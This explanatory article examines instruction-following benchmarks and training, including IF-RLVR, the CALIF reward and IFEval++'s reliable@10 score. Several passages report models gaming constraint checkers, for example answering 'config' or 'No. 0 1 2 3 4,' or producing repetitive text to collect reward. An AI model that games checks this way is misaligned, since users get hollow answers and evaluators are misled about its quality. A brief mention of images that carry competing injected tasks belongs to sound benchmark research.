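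Among current frontier models, those that satisfied more constraints tended to write lower-quality responses. To check whether those models were worse at the requests themselves, Yoon and colleagues also gave every model the requests without constraints, and all of them scored well. Adding the constraints lowered quality, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied the most constraints.

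In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro was given only the request and wrote a substantive explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When a constraint to include exactly five numbers was added, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This passed the check because it contains five numbers, but its quality rating was 2.00.

The constraints themselves partly explain the pattern across models. Some make a good answer harder to write, as in the tiramisu recipe with no repeated words, so a model that obeys more of them will more often write a worse answer. The rating method could also exaggerate the loss. Yoon and colleagues took their judge prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues, who had the judge compare each response with a version of the request that left out the constraint. A judge that isn't shown the constraint may mark down a response for a feature the user asked for, such as putting each word on its own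 line. But neither point justifies the DeepSeek response, because the model could surely have adapted its original explanation to contain five numbers.

Training experiments give more direct evidence because they compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Yoon and colleagues tested three pairs of OLMo 3 models. In each pair, the version trained with reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints than the earlier DPO version, but its responses were lower in quality. Ai2 also trained OLMo 3 on other tasks at the same stage, so the constraint checkers may not have caused the whole decline in quality.

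Yoon and colleagues therefore ran IF-RLVR themselves in five settings: on Tülu 3 8B's DPO checkpoint, and on two small Qwen3 models, each with and without a reasoning stage called thinking mode. The training data contained 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

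Quality fell most, by 2.05 points, where the response went from failing the checks to passing them. But it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts the model had passed both before and after training, so IF-RLVR made some answers worse without improving their benchmark results. Compliance improved most on word constraints, which the untrained models satisfied least often, but quality also fell most on them.

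In one published example, the user asked for an explanation of a Python function with no word repeated more than five times. Before training, the small Qwen3 model wrote an adequate short explanation, which passed the checker. After IF-RLVR, it answered only "config", which also passed, but the judge's rating fell from 7 to 1.

Only GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of these trained models' responses. Its instructions list depth as a criterion, so a very short response will almost certainly lose points. The average drop in ratings depends on this judge and its scale, and human raters might find a larger or smaller drop.

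Evidence that doesn't depend on a judge supports the finding that the answers became thinner. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain for 180 steps. The model's IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0, while the median length of its responses to a separate set of prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words. Some rewarded responses consisted of little more than the required keywords, and some later ones had empty section headings.

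### Rewarding the request as well

One remedy is to reward quality directly, which Pyatkin and colleagues tried using a reward model, a separate network that scores the quality of a response. If a response met at least one constraint, they added 1 to its reward when the network's score was above 7 and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. The resulting model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, compared with 21.3 after training on the checkers alone and 33.5 before any of this training. But it scored only 30 on IFBench, so it had lost most of the improvement on new constraints.

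Yoon and colleagues looked for a signal that wouldn't need a second model. They began with Bayes' rule, a basic identity of probability. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ a response. The probability of a response given both the request and the constraints is

$$p(y\mid x,c)=p(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{p(c\mid y,x)}{p(c\mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so it makes no difference to which response is best. Taking logarithms, the best response is the one that maximises

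$$\log p(c\mid y,x)+\log p(y\mid x).$$

The IF-RLVR reward uses the checkers in place of $p(c\mid y,x)$, which is high when the response satisfies the constraints. It omits $p(y\mid x)$, which is high when the response is a likely answer to the request alone. This omission fits the examples well, since "config" satisfies its constraint but is a very unlikely reply to someone who wants a function explained.

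A language model can estimate $p(y\mid x)$, because it assigns a probability to each token (fragment of text) that might come next. Yoon and colleagues use the average log-likelihood per token,

$$\ell(y;x)=\frac{\log\pi(y_1\mid x)+\log\pi(y_2\mid x,y_1)+\dots+\log\pi(y_K\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{K-1})}{K},$$

where $\pi$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training and $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are the $K$ tokens of the response. Values closer to zero mean that the response is more predictable given the request.

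Simply adding a bonus for predictable text made responses worse. On Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, this reward cut response quality from 3.98 to 1.91 and increased the average response length from 485 tokens to 1,677. Responses became highly repetitive because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict, so repetition was another way to earn reward without giving a better answer.

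Their method, CALIF (short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards a middle range of predictability instead. Before training starts, the frozen model writes two responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. Each is then scored for how likely it is as an answer to the request alone. Call the score of the constrained response $\ell_0$ and that of the unconstrained response $\ell_1$. If $\ell$ is the score of a new response during training and $r$ is the share of constraints it meets, the reward is

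$$R_{\text{CALIF}}=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0,\\ r+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r>0] & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1,\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1.\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[r>0]$ equals 1 if the response meets at least one constraint and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a small bonus, set to 0.1 in the main experiments. A response that is less natural than the model's old constrained answer still gets credit for the constraints it meets, but no bonus. A response that is more predictable than the model's ordinary answer gets zero reward, which removes the incentive to repeat phrases. In the unusual case where $\ell_0$ exceeds $\ell_1$, no response gets the bonus, and the reward is $r$ up to $\ell_1$ and zero above it.

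These are the averages across the five settings:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level but raised satisfaction less than half as much as IF-RLVR did. Some of the difference was probably not worth having, since IF-RLVR's total includes responses like "config". The averages don't show how much of the difference came from such responses and how much came from real skill that training with CALIF didn't produce.

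Yoon and colleagues also tested a simpler fix, which was to strengthen IF-RLVR's normally mild penalty for drifting from the original model. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left satisfaction at 23.00, barely above the 22.22 before training, whereas CALIF reached 28.78 with similar quality. Removing the lower limit from CALIF's reward reduced quality to 2.16, the same as under IF-RLVR, and removing the upper limit reduced it to 3.51.

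The method depends on the original model being a reasonable guide. Predictability is only a stand-in for quality, and a response above the upper limit gets no reward even if it is excellent and meets every constraint. Training with an LLM judge's scores as the bonus generally produced higher quality ratings than CALIF did. On Tülu, training with a stronger judge produced a quality rating of 5.43, against 5.23 for CALIF, but lower satisfaction (26.89 against 29.78). That judge has 30 billion parameters, which adds to the compute needed for training.

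Yoon and colleagues also tested CALIF on three benchmarks it hadn't trained for, which grade responses against detailed criteria, including whether the content is right. Across five settings and nine measures, CALIF beat the original model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR beat it in 14. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared pairs of IFBench responses, with each pair shown in both orders, CALIF beat IF-RLVR 78% of the time, counting ties as half a win. These results make it less likely that the quality difference is a quirk of one rating scale, but they still rely heavily on LLM judges.

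### Other languages, images and parts of a document

Three benchmarks from 2026 extend automatic checking to more languages, to images, and to individual sections of a document. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan et al., 2026) covers 14 Indic languages with about 800 human-verified prompts each, some translated from IFEval and others based on Indic-language texts. On the IFEval prompts, GPT-5 scored 95.0% in English and averaged 88.9% in the Indic languages, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.6% to 38.2%. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni et al., 2026) adds images and Chinese, with separate checkers for each language because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Some of its images contain a written task that competes with the user's request to transcribe the text, and a model fails if it carries out the task instead. *LIFT-Bench* (Goldstein et al., 2026) attaches constraints to particular sections of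 a document, such as one section in German, and includes the required content in the score. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on these prompts but 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole response. An LLM judge grades the content, which makes the score somewhat less certain than that of a purely programmatic test but allows it to reflect whether the model did what the user asked.

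## IFEval++: requiring a model to pass ten versions of each prompt

IFBench tests models on new types of constraint, while Dong and colleagues kept IFEval's 25 types and varied the prompts. To explain why, they imagine two models that both score 100% on a benchmark, but only one still follows instructions when users make similar demands with small differences. A benchmark with only one version of each prompt doesn't measure this difference, which they call nuance-oriented reliability. They surveyed 36 instruction-following benchmarks and found that most aimed to cover more kinds of tasks and constraints, not to compare a model's results on closely related prompts.

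Dong and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, released the IFEval++ benchmark in December 2025 and published the paper at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2026. The name refers to C++, the successor to the programming language C.

### A pilot with word limits

Before building the benchmark, the researchers tested how much a small change in a number could matter. They took 48 IFEval prompts that constrain the number of words and had GPT-5-mini turn each one into a template with blanks for the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and the number. They filled each template with every combination of the three relations and the 76 multiples of 10 from 50 to 800, which gave 3 × 76 × 48 = 10,944 prompts. They ran these on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters.

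Compliance rose and fell sharply as the number changed. Changing the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" words could make many previously passing prompts fail. "Around" was harder than the other two relations, and its results were even less stable. The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same instability.

The failures in the 600-word example are odd because any response of 600 words or fewer also satisfies the new limit of 610. The model may have had trouble with the number 610, but any edit to a prompt can lead a model to write a different text, and if its answers tend to run close to the limit, some of the new ones will go over it. By default, the researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt gets one response. That isn't enough to distinguish a real difficulty with particular numbers from going over the limit by chance.

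### Writing and filtering the prompts

IFEval++ has 541 test cases, one for each IFEval prompt. Each case contains the original, with the corrections described earlier, and nine cousin prompts written by a language model. The pipeline has four steps:

1. **Rephrase the prompt.** The model rewrites the whole prompt in three ways. Its instructions tell it to keep every number, link and formatting requirement and to add nothing. It must write in English even if the original is in another language, and it must not touch any sentence that the response has to repeat.
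2. **Add a constraint.** The model writes three more versions by copying the original word for word and adding one sentence with an extra format requirement. This is meant to be compatible with the original constraints, and the checker doesn't grade it.
3. **Change a constraint or the task.** If a constraint has an adjustable value, such as a number of words, the model changes the value and updates the checker's settings. If it has none, the model changes the task and keeps the constraint. This produces the last three versions.
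4. **Filter the results.** GPT-5-mini reviews each new prompt and rejects any that look faulty. The researchers repeat the process until every test case has nine valid cousins.

The paper's main text describes the prompts from the third step as differing in "subtle ways", but the instructions to the model call for a new constraint or task that is typically "more challenging" than the original. For changed constraints, they also call for increasingly difficult versions. A third of the cousin prompts are therefore meant to be harder than the originals.

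For the filtering step, GPT-5-mini receives the prompt, the checker's settings and the checker's source code. It has to confirm that the prompt requires whatever the settings test, that a response in the requested format could pass, and that nothing else in the prompt conflicts with the graded constraints. A prompt that requires JSON output plus a line of plain text would fail the last check. GPT-5-mini is instructed to be harsh and to treat a prompt as invalid by default. Including the code is sensible because most of the faults in the original IFEval were mismatches between a prompt and its checker.

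To test the filter, the researchers had the writing model insert errors on purpose. The filter caught 898 of 900 faulty prompts, but the researchers had used those prompts to refine its instructions. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 new ones, a recall (share of faulty prompts caught) of 99.9%. Accidental errors may well be harder to spot than deliberate ones, so recall could be lower in ordinary use.

They also report a precision of 90.0% on IFEval's 541 uncorrected prompts. Precision normally means the share of flagged prompts that are faulty, but here it may mean the share of all prompts that the filter accepted, since they note in a footnote that many of the flagged prompts were flawed or ambiguous. In that case, the filter flagged about 54 prompts, close to the 49 that the researchers corrected. Under either definition, wrongly rejecting a good prompt does little harm, because the pipeline can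 generate another.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a filter based on a language model may have biases or make mistakes, and say they also put substantial but undocumented effort into checking its results by hand. As further evidence that the prompts are valid, they note that GPT-5 passed all ten versions in 424 of the 541 test cases (78.4%). This is good evidence for those 424 cases, since GPT-5 met the demands in them. In the other 117, the fault could lie with GPT-5 or with a prompt.

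### The reliable@k score

The researchers score models with a measure they call reliable@k, the share of test cases in which a model passes all *k* versions. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the model's response to version $j$ of test case $i$ passes, and 0 if it fails. With $N$ test cases,

$$\text{reliable@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}=k\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the full benchmark, $N$ is 541 and $k$ is 10. A response passes only if it meets every graded constraint under strict checking. When $k$ is 1, only the original prompt counts, and the score is ordinary IFEval accuracy.

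Here are invented results for a model on four test cases:

| Test case | Original | Rephrased | Added constraint | Changed constraint or task | All ten passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✗ ✓ | No |
| Limerick | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | Yes |
| Riddle | ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | No |
| Cover letter | ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | No |

The model passes three of the four original prompts, so its accuracy is 75%. Of its 40 responses, 37 pass, but the three failures are in three different test cases, so its reliable@10 is only 25%. If all three had been in the same test case, reliable@10 would have been 75%.

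Because the original is one of the ten versions, reliable@10 cannot exceed accuracy on the originals. Adding more versions can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. In a separate experiment that kept adding rephrased prompts, the test became steadily harder up to about *k* = 16. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini had similar scores when *k* was small, but GPT-4.1-mini pulled ahead as *k* grew. A large *k* can therefore distinguish models that score similarly on a single version, but it requires generating many more responses.

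### Results for 46 models

The researchers tested 20 proprietary models and 26 open ones. They used greedy decoding and each developer's default system message (standing instructions that come before the user's prompt), and they turned reasoning on for models that support it. These are some of the results:

| Model | IFEval accuracy | reliable@10 | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
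| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 17.5 | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 21.1 | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 61.6 | 22.7 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 58.8 | 28.8 | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 34.8 | 38.2 | 52.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 27.9 | 33.7 | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 35.8 | 61.8% |

The relative drop is the loss in points divided by the original accuracy. GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop of any model, 18.3%: it passed 519 of the original prompts but passed all ten versions in only 424 cases. Qwen3-0.6B went from 314 to 120, a drop of 61.8%.

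The abstract reports performance drops of up to 61.8%, a figure that comes from the smallest model in the study. The median relative drop across all 46 models was about 33%, and only five models lost more than half their passes. Relative drops also make weak models look worse. For example, Qwen2.5-7B lost more points than Qwen3-0.6B, but its relative drop was smaller because it started from a higher score.

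The figure compares accuracy on one prompt with success on all ten, and six of the nine cousin prompts add a constraint, change one, or change the task. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) misleadingly describes the figure as a fall in IFEval scores when prompts are reformulated, and gives reordered instructions and rephrased constraints as examples of reformulation.

Rankings changed too. Gemma 3 27B, from Google, was 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval accuracy and seventh on reliable@10. Dong and colleagues conclude that reliability is a "second-order property" that accuracy on single prompts doesn't capture. Gemma's jump of ten places somewhat overstates the change, because only 2.2 points, or about 12 test cases, separate the open models in second to eighth place. Still, a model that beat Gemma by 4.1 points on IFEval finished just behind it on IFEval++.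 Across the whole list, the two rankings mostly agree. On both, GPT-5 is first among proprietary models, Llama 3.3 70B is first among open models, and Qwen3-0.6B is last.

### Size, generation and reasoning

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer. OpenAI's scores rose from 27.9 for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 78.4 for GPT-5, released in August 2025, but those two models differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell why. Two of Meta's models are easier to compare. Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.1, and Llama 3.3 70B, released five months later, scored 71.0. Both have 70 billion parameters and training data that ends in December 2023, so the improvement probably came from a change in how Meta trained the model.

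It isn't clear what that change was. A developer that trains on IFEval's constraint types, as Nvidia reported doing, might raise its model's scores on both IFEval and IFEval++.

Larger models usually score higher than smaller ones. In the Qwen3 family, reliable@10 rises from 22.2 at 0.6 billion parameters to 58.8 at 8 billion. But Qwen3-14B scores higher on reliable@10 than Qwen3-32B, despite being less accurate on IFEval. The researchers take this to mean that a model only needs to exceed a certain size to be highly reliable. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, especially since they also report large differences between models of similar size from different developers, such as Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-32B.

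The evidence on whether reasoning makes models more reliable is mixed. Reasoning models have become increasingly reliable, but Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason before answering, beat the next open model by 7.6 points. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. More reasoning usually helped, most of all for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. After reading the models' reasoning, the researchers concluded that it can help a model work out what the user wants and adapt the response.

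The kind of change mattered as well, and most models coped better with rephrased prompts than with added or changed constraints.

### Stable and unstable constraint types

Dong and colleagues also broke the results down by type of constraint for six models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) and Qwen3-32B. The table shows the models' average scores on some of the 25 types.

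| Constraint | Starting score | reliable@10 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include a title in double angle brackets | 99.1 | 96.0 | 3.1 |
| Add a postscript | 98.9 | 94.0 | 4.9 |
| Use a set number of bullet points | 94.8 | 88.1 | 6.7 |
| Use no commas | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| Write entirely in lower case | 93.0 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Avoid certain words | 94.3 | 69.8 | 24.5 |
| Meet a word count | 89.7 | 63.3 | 26.4 |
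| Meet a sentence count | 86.2 | 55.4 | 30.8 |
| Use a set number of words in capitals | 78.5 | 45.8 | 32.7 |
| Answer in JSON | 92.5 | 56.8 | 35.7 |
| Write entirely in capitals | 79.7 | 38.7 | 41.0 |

The paper calls the starting score "standard accuracy", but it seems to be the average pass rate over all ten versions. For prompts that ask for a response in capitals, every model's reliable@10 is a multiple of 4%, as it would be with 25 test cases. Accuracy on 25 original prompts would also be a multiple of 4%, but GPT-5's starting score is 80.4%, which fits 201 passes out of 250 (25 cases with ten versions each). If so, the drops in this table aren't directly comparable with the overall drops, which start from accuracy on the original prompts.

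Models were most consistent at adding titles and postscripts, which take only one line. A response in capitals fails if any letter is lower case, and even GPT-5 passed all ten versions in only 44% of these cases, its lowest result on any instruction type. Qwen3-32B passed all ten in 12%. The researchers suggest that training may not teach models which tokens contain lower-case letters. Models did much better at writing entirely in lower case, which is compatible with this explanation because ordinary text is mostly lower case already, so they have far fewer letters to change.

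The models differed widely on constraints that involve counting. GPT-5's score for word counts fell from 96.0 to 88.0, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.1 to 40.0. For the number of times a letter appears, GPT-5's score fell from 97.0 to 87.9 and GPT-4.1's from 70.3 to 30.3. The researchers suspect that word counts are difficult because models process text as tokens, which don't always correspond to whole words. This probably makes counting harder for every model, but GPT-5's results show that a model can largely overcome this difficulty.

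On the JSON cases, by contrast, all six models scored between 52.9 and 64.7 on reliable@10, and GPT-5 tied for last. These percentages fit 17 test cases, so GPT-5 passed nine and the best model passed 11. Models that differ so much elsewhere would not normally score so similarly on a fairly easy format. This may be because several of the JSON cases include a faulty or unusually hard version, such as one with an added format rule that is difficult to follow inside JSON. One such version would be enough to make every model fail the whole test case. With so few cases, the similarity could also be partly a coincidence.

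### Cost and coverage

A full run of IFEval++ requires ten times as many responses as IFEval. Dong and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that future versions could keep only the prompts that best separate models. They also note that they tested only one benchmark, primarily in English, and that the checkers don't grade the content of a response. They argue that the method could extend to other languages if someone translated the prompts and adapted the checkers.

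The models are also dated now, with the oldest from November 2023 and the newest, including an updated Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025. GPT-5's 78.4 is the best score among models available at that time. Newer models may well score higher, since IFEval accuracy and reliable@10 both tended to rise with each generation, but it is unknown how far their reliable@10 would still fall below their IFEval accuracy.

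## How much of the IFEval++ drop comes from wording

GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original IFEval prompts but passed all ten versions in 78.4% of the IFEval++ test cases. Sensitivity to wording could explain some of that 17.5-point difference. The rest could come from the rule that all ten versions must pass, from chance, from cousin prompts that ask for something harder, or from scoring errors. The published results are detailed enough to put rough limits on most of these.

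### The all-pass rule

A model that paid no attention to phrasing would still score lower on reliable@10 than on ordinary accuracy, provided that it sometimes failed. Suppose a model passes any prompt with probability 0.959, and its result on one version gives no information about its result on the next. The probability of ten passes is

$$0.959^{10}\approx 0.658.$$

So a drop from 95.9% to 65.8% is possible even if none of the ten versions is harder than the others. GPT-5 did about 13 points better than that. The same calculation for other models gives even larger differences:

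| Model | IFEval accuracy | Ten independent tries | Actual reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 65.8% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 43.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 26.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | 22.2% |

The models score higher than calculated because their failures cluster in the same test cases. Suppose a model is given 100 test cases with ten versions each and fails 41 of the 1,000 prompts, for an average compliance of 95.9%. If each failure falls in a different test case, the model passes all ten versions of only 59 cases. It passes all ten versions of 95 cases if the failures are packed as tightly as possible, taking up all of four cases and one version of a fifth.

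Failures should cluster somewhat, since the ten versions of a case usually share the same type of constraint. A model that can't write an entire response in capitals will probably fail several versions of any prompt that requires it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a paper on testing models that rarely fail, reports a similar pattern in school mathematics. It varied the details of templated word problems and found that a small subset of the inputs caused most of the failures.

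Clustering also affects comparisons between models. If two models have the same average compliance, the one whose failures are concentrated in a few cases will get a higher reliable@10 than the one whose failures are spread across many. This may partly explain why Gemma 3 27B ranked ten places higher on reliable@10 than on accuracy, though the overall scores aren't enough to check.

The results for responses written entirely in capitals show how far reliable@10 can fall below average compliance. The starting scores that Dong and colleagues list for six models on these cases are all consistent with a total of 250 responses, which supports reading them as averages over all ten versions. Llama 3.3 70B complied with 82.4% of the prompts but passed all ten versions in 32.0% of the cases. Both figures describe the same 250 responses, so the 50-point gap between them is not a fall in compliance.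 It arises because the 44 failures were spread over 17 of the 25 cases.

### Running the same prompt ten times

Dong and colleagues ran each IFEval prompt ten times on each of four models, at temperature 1, to see how much a model's results vary when the prompt doesn't change. They then calculated pass^10, the share of prompts that a model passes in all ten runs.

| Model | Accuracy | pass^10 | reliable@10 | Accuracy minus pass^10 | pass^10 minus reliable@10 |
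|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 6.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 | 20.0 | 18.2 |

Repeating an identical prompt produced more than half of the IFEval++ drop for the three Qwen models and about a third of it for Llama. For all four models, reliable@10 was still 12 to 18 points below pass^10, so rerunning the original prompts doesn't reproduce the whole drop.

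The two experiments used different decoding, so we can't simply attribute the first difference to chance and the second to changing the prompt. The models answered the cousin prompts with greedy decoding and the pass^10 prompts at temperature 1. At that temperature, a model sometimes picks less probable tokens, which may lead to extra failures. If so, pass^10 exaggerates how much of the drop on IFEval++ is due to chance.

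Greedy decoding doesn't remove chance from the comparison. As in the pilot with word limits, any edit to the prompt can change the response, and a single failure could mean that the model nearly always fails that version or that it usually passes and failed this time by chance. Dong and colleagues describe pass^10 as measuring the effect of random noise and reliable@10 as measuring the effect of small changes in meaning or wording. In practice the two overlap, because a model that writes close to a word limit can fail because of either.

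A cleaner experiment would run every version ten times at the same temperature and compare the versions' pass rates. This would take 54,100 responses per model, which is feasible for small models. Dong and colleagues sampled the cousin prompts repeatedly for another experiment, but they reported whether at least one response to each prompt passed, which doesn't give the pass rate.

### Rephrased, added and changed

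For each kind of change, Dong and colleagues also report reliable@4, the share of test cases in which a model passes the original and all three cousins of that kind.

| Model | Original only | With three rephrased prompts | With three added constraints | With three changed constraints or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |

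Rephrasing reduced both models' performance the least. Dong and colleagues expected this, since rephrasing a prompt doesn't change the response it requires. They suggest that added and changed constraints make a response harder to plan and write, even when the changes are slight.

Prompts with added constraints keep the original text intact, so the wording of the graded constraint doesn't change. They still caused more failures than rewriting the entire prompt did. Llama lost 12.1 points from added constraints and 3.2 from rephrasing.

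Converting the percentages to test cases shows that rephrasing can explain at most 30 of the 95 cases that make up GPT-5's 17.5-point drop. GPT-5 failed the original prompt in 22 of the 541 cases. In another 95, it passed the original but failed at least one cousin prompt. Of those 95 cases, 30 included a failure on a rephrased prompt, 51 on a prompt with an added constraint, and 39 on one with a changed constraint or task. These counts add up to more than 95 because some cases included more than one kind of failure.

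Rephrasing was therefore involved in at most 30 of the 95 cases, or 5.5 of the 17.5 points. In many of those 30, GPT-5 may also have failed a prompt with an added or changed constraint, and would then have failed the case anyway. Prompts with added or changed constraints account for at most 51 + 39 = 90 cases, so at least five were due to rephrasing alone. Without the rephrased prompts, GPT-5 would have scored between 79.3% and 83.9% instead of 78.4%.

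The limit is tighter for Llama. In 114 cases it passed the original prompt but failed a cousin, and only 17 of these included a failure on a rephrased prompt. Those 17 cases account for about 3 of the 21 points it lost, and all of them may also have included another kind of failure.

These two models are among the best in the study, and many of the others lost more points to rephrasing. The next 18 open models behind Llama lost between 6 and 13 points, typically about 10, when they had to pass three rephrased prompts as well as the original. Qwen3-4B lost 10.7 points this way, out of a total drop of 32.7, so rephrasing could explain at most about a third of its drop. For a few other models, the maximum is slightly more than a third.

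A single paraphrase can lower a weak model's score substantially. Qwen3-0.6B passed 58.0% of the original prompts but passed both the original and one rephrased version in only 47.5% of cases, so it failed the paraphrase in 57 of the 314 cases where it had passed the original. It may also have passed the paraphrase in some of the 227 cases where it had failed the original, but reliable@k ignores these because a case with a failed original can never count as a success. If 57 passes became failures and 57 failures became passes, average compliance would be unchanged, but the reliability score would still fall by 10.5 points.

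The split by kind also limits how far GPT-5's average compliance could have fallen. It passed the original and all three rephrased prompts in 90.4% of cases, so it must have passed each rephrased prompt at least 90.4% of the time. The same reasoning gives at least 86.5% for added constraints and 88.7% for changes. Across all ten versions, average compliance was therefore at least

$$\frac{95.9+3(90.4)+3(86.5)+3(88.7)}{10}\approx 89.3\%.$$

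Average compliance was therefore at most 6.6 points lower than on the originals. The true drop is probably smaller, because this calculation assumes that whenever GPT-5 failed one cousin of a given kind, it failed all three. GPT-5's starting scores for the 25 constraint types, which cover all ten versions, average 96.3%, although this average gives rare types the same weight as common ones.

### Could the scoring be at fault?

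Apparent sensitivity to wording can also come from a scoring method that marks good answers as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this on seven models and six question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. They had GPT-4o write 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the labels on the answer options and how the response was requested, but left the questions unchanged. They scored most of the results twice, once with each benchmark's usual automatic method and once with an LLM judge that compared each response with the correct answer.

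The largest difference was on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The usual method there takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, rather than grading a written response. This can go wrong if the model would have begun its answer some other way.

By that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the LLM judge scored the model's written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues report a range of 0.17 under the judge, but 12 scores with a range that wide would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03, so the range was probably 0.017.

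Model rankings also became more stable. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation rather than a flaw in the models.

Their evidence is strong for the kind of benchmark they tested, but it doesn't transfer easily to IFEval. In a science question, the form of the answer is incidental. "B", "(2)" and "the mitochondria" can all be correct, and a scorer that accepts only one of them will mark correct answers wrong. In IFEval, the form is what the user asked for. If the user bans commas, a judge that overlooks a comma because the answer is otherwise good will pass a response that should fail.

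Hua and colleagues' results on MATH, a set of competition problems, also show that a rule-based scorer can be stable. The MATH scorer simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it can recognise the same answer in different forms. The rank correlation between templates was 0.96 with both this scorer and the judge. Stability depends on whether the program accepts every valid answer, which is easy to arrange for many of IFEval's constraints. For example, a program checking that a response has no commas only has to search for commas, so it won't reject a valid response.

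Other IFEval checkers are more fragile. Strict checks can fail a response over bold type or an opening remark, and rewording the prompt might change how often a model adds these. Dong and colleagues used only strict scoring. In 2023, only 13 GPT-4 responses (2.4% of the total) failed strict scoring but passed loose scoring, but a similar rate could matter more when one failure in ten responses fails the whole test case. Running the loose checks on the existing responses would show how much of the drop comes from such formatting and opening remarks.

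For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The results show why studies of prompt sensitivity can seem to disagree. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge. They take this as evidence that templates make little difference to correctness. But for the other 27% of questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even with people doing the grading. Average accuracy can stay almost constant despite these changes, because gains on some questions offset losses on others, whereas a rule like reliable@10 would count every one of those questions as a failure.

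### Faulty rewrites

A rewritten prompt can also be faulty, and under the all-pass rule, one prompt that is impossible to pass fails its whole test case. IFEval++ contains 4,869 cousin prompts. If 1% were impossible to pass and each fell in a different test case, no model could score above 91% on reliable@10.

The filter that reviewed the prompts was instructed not to count a requirement as equivalent if it was stricter or looser than the checker's setting, so it should reject a paraphrase that loosens a word limit. But it never received the original prompt, so it couldn't detect whether a paraphrase had changed the request, for instance by asking for a longer or more detailed article. Such a prompt would still be a valid test, but it wouldn't be a pure rewording.

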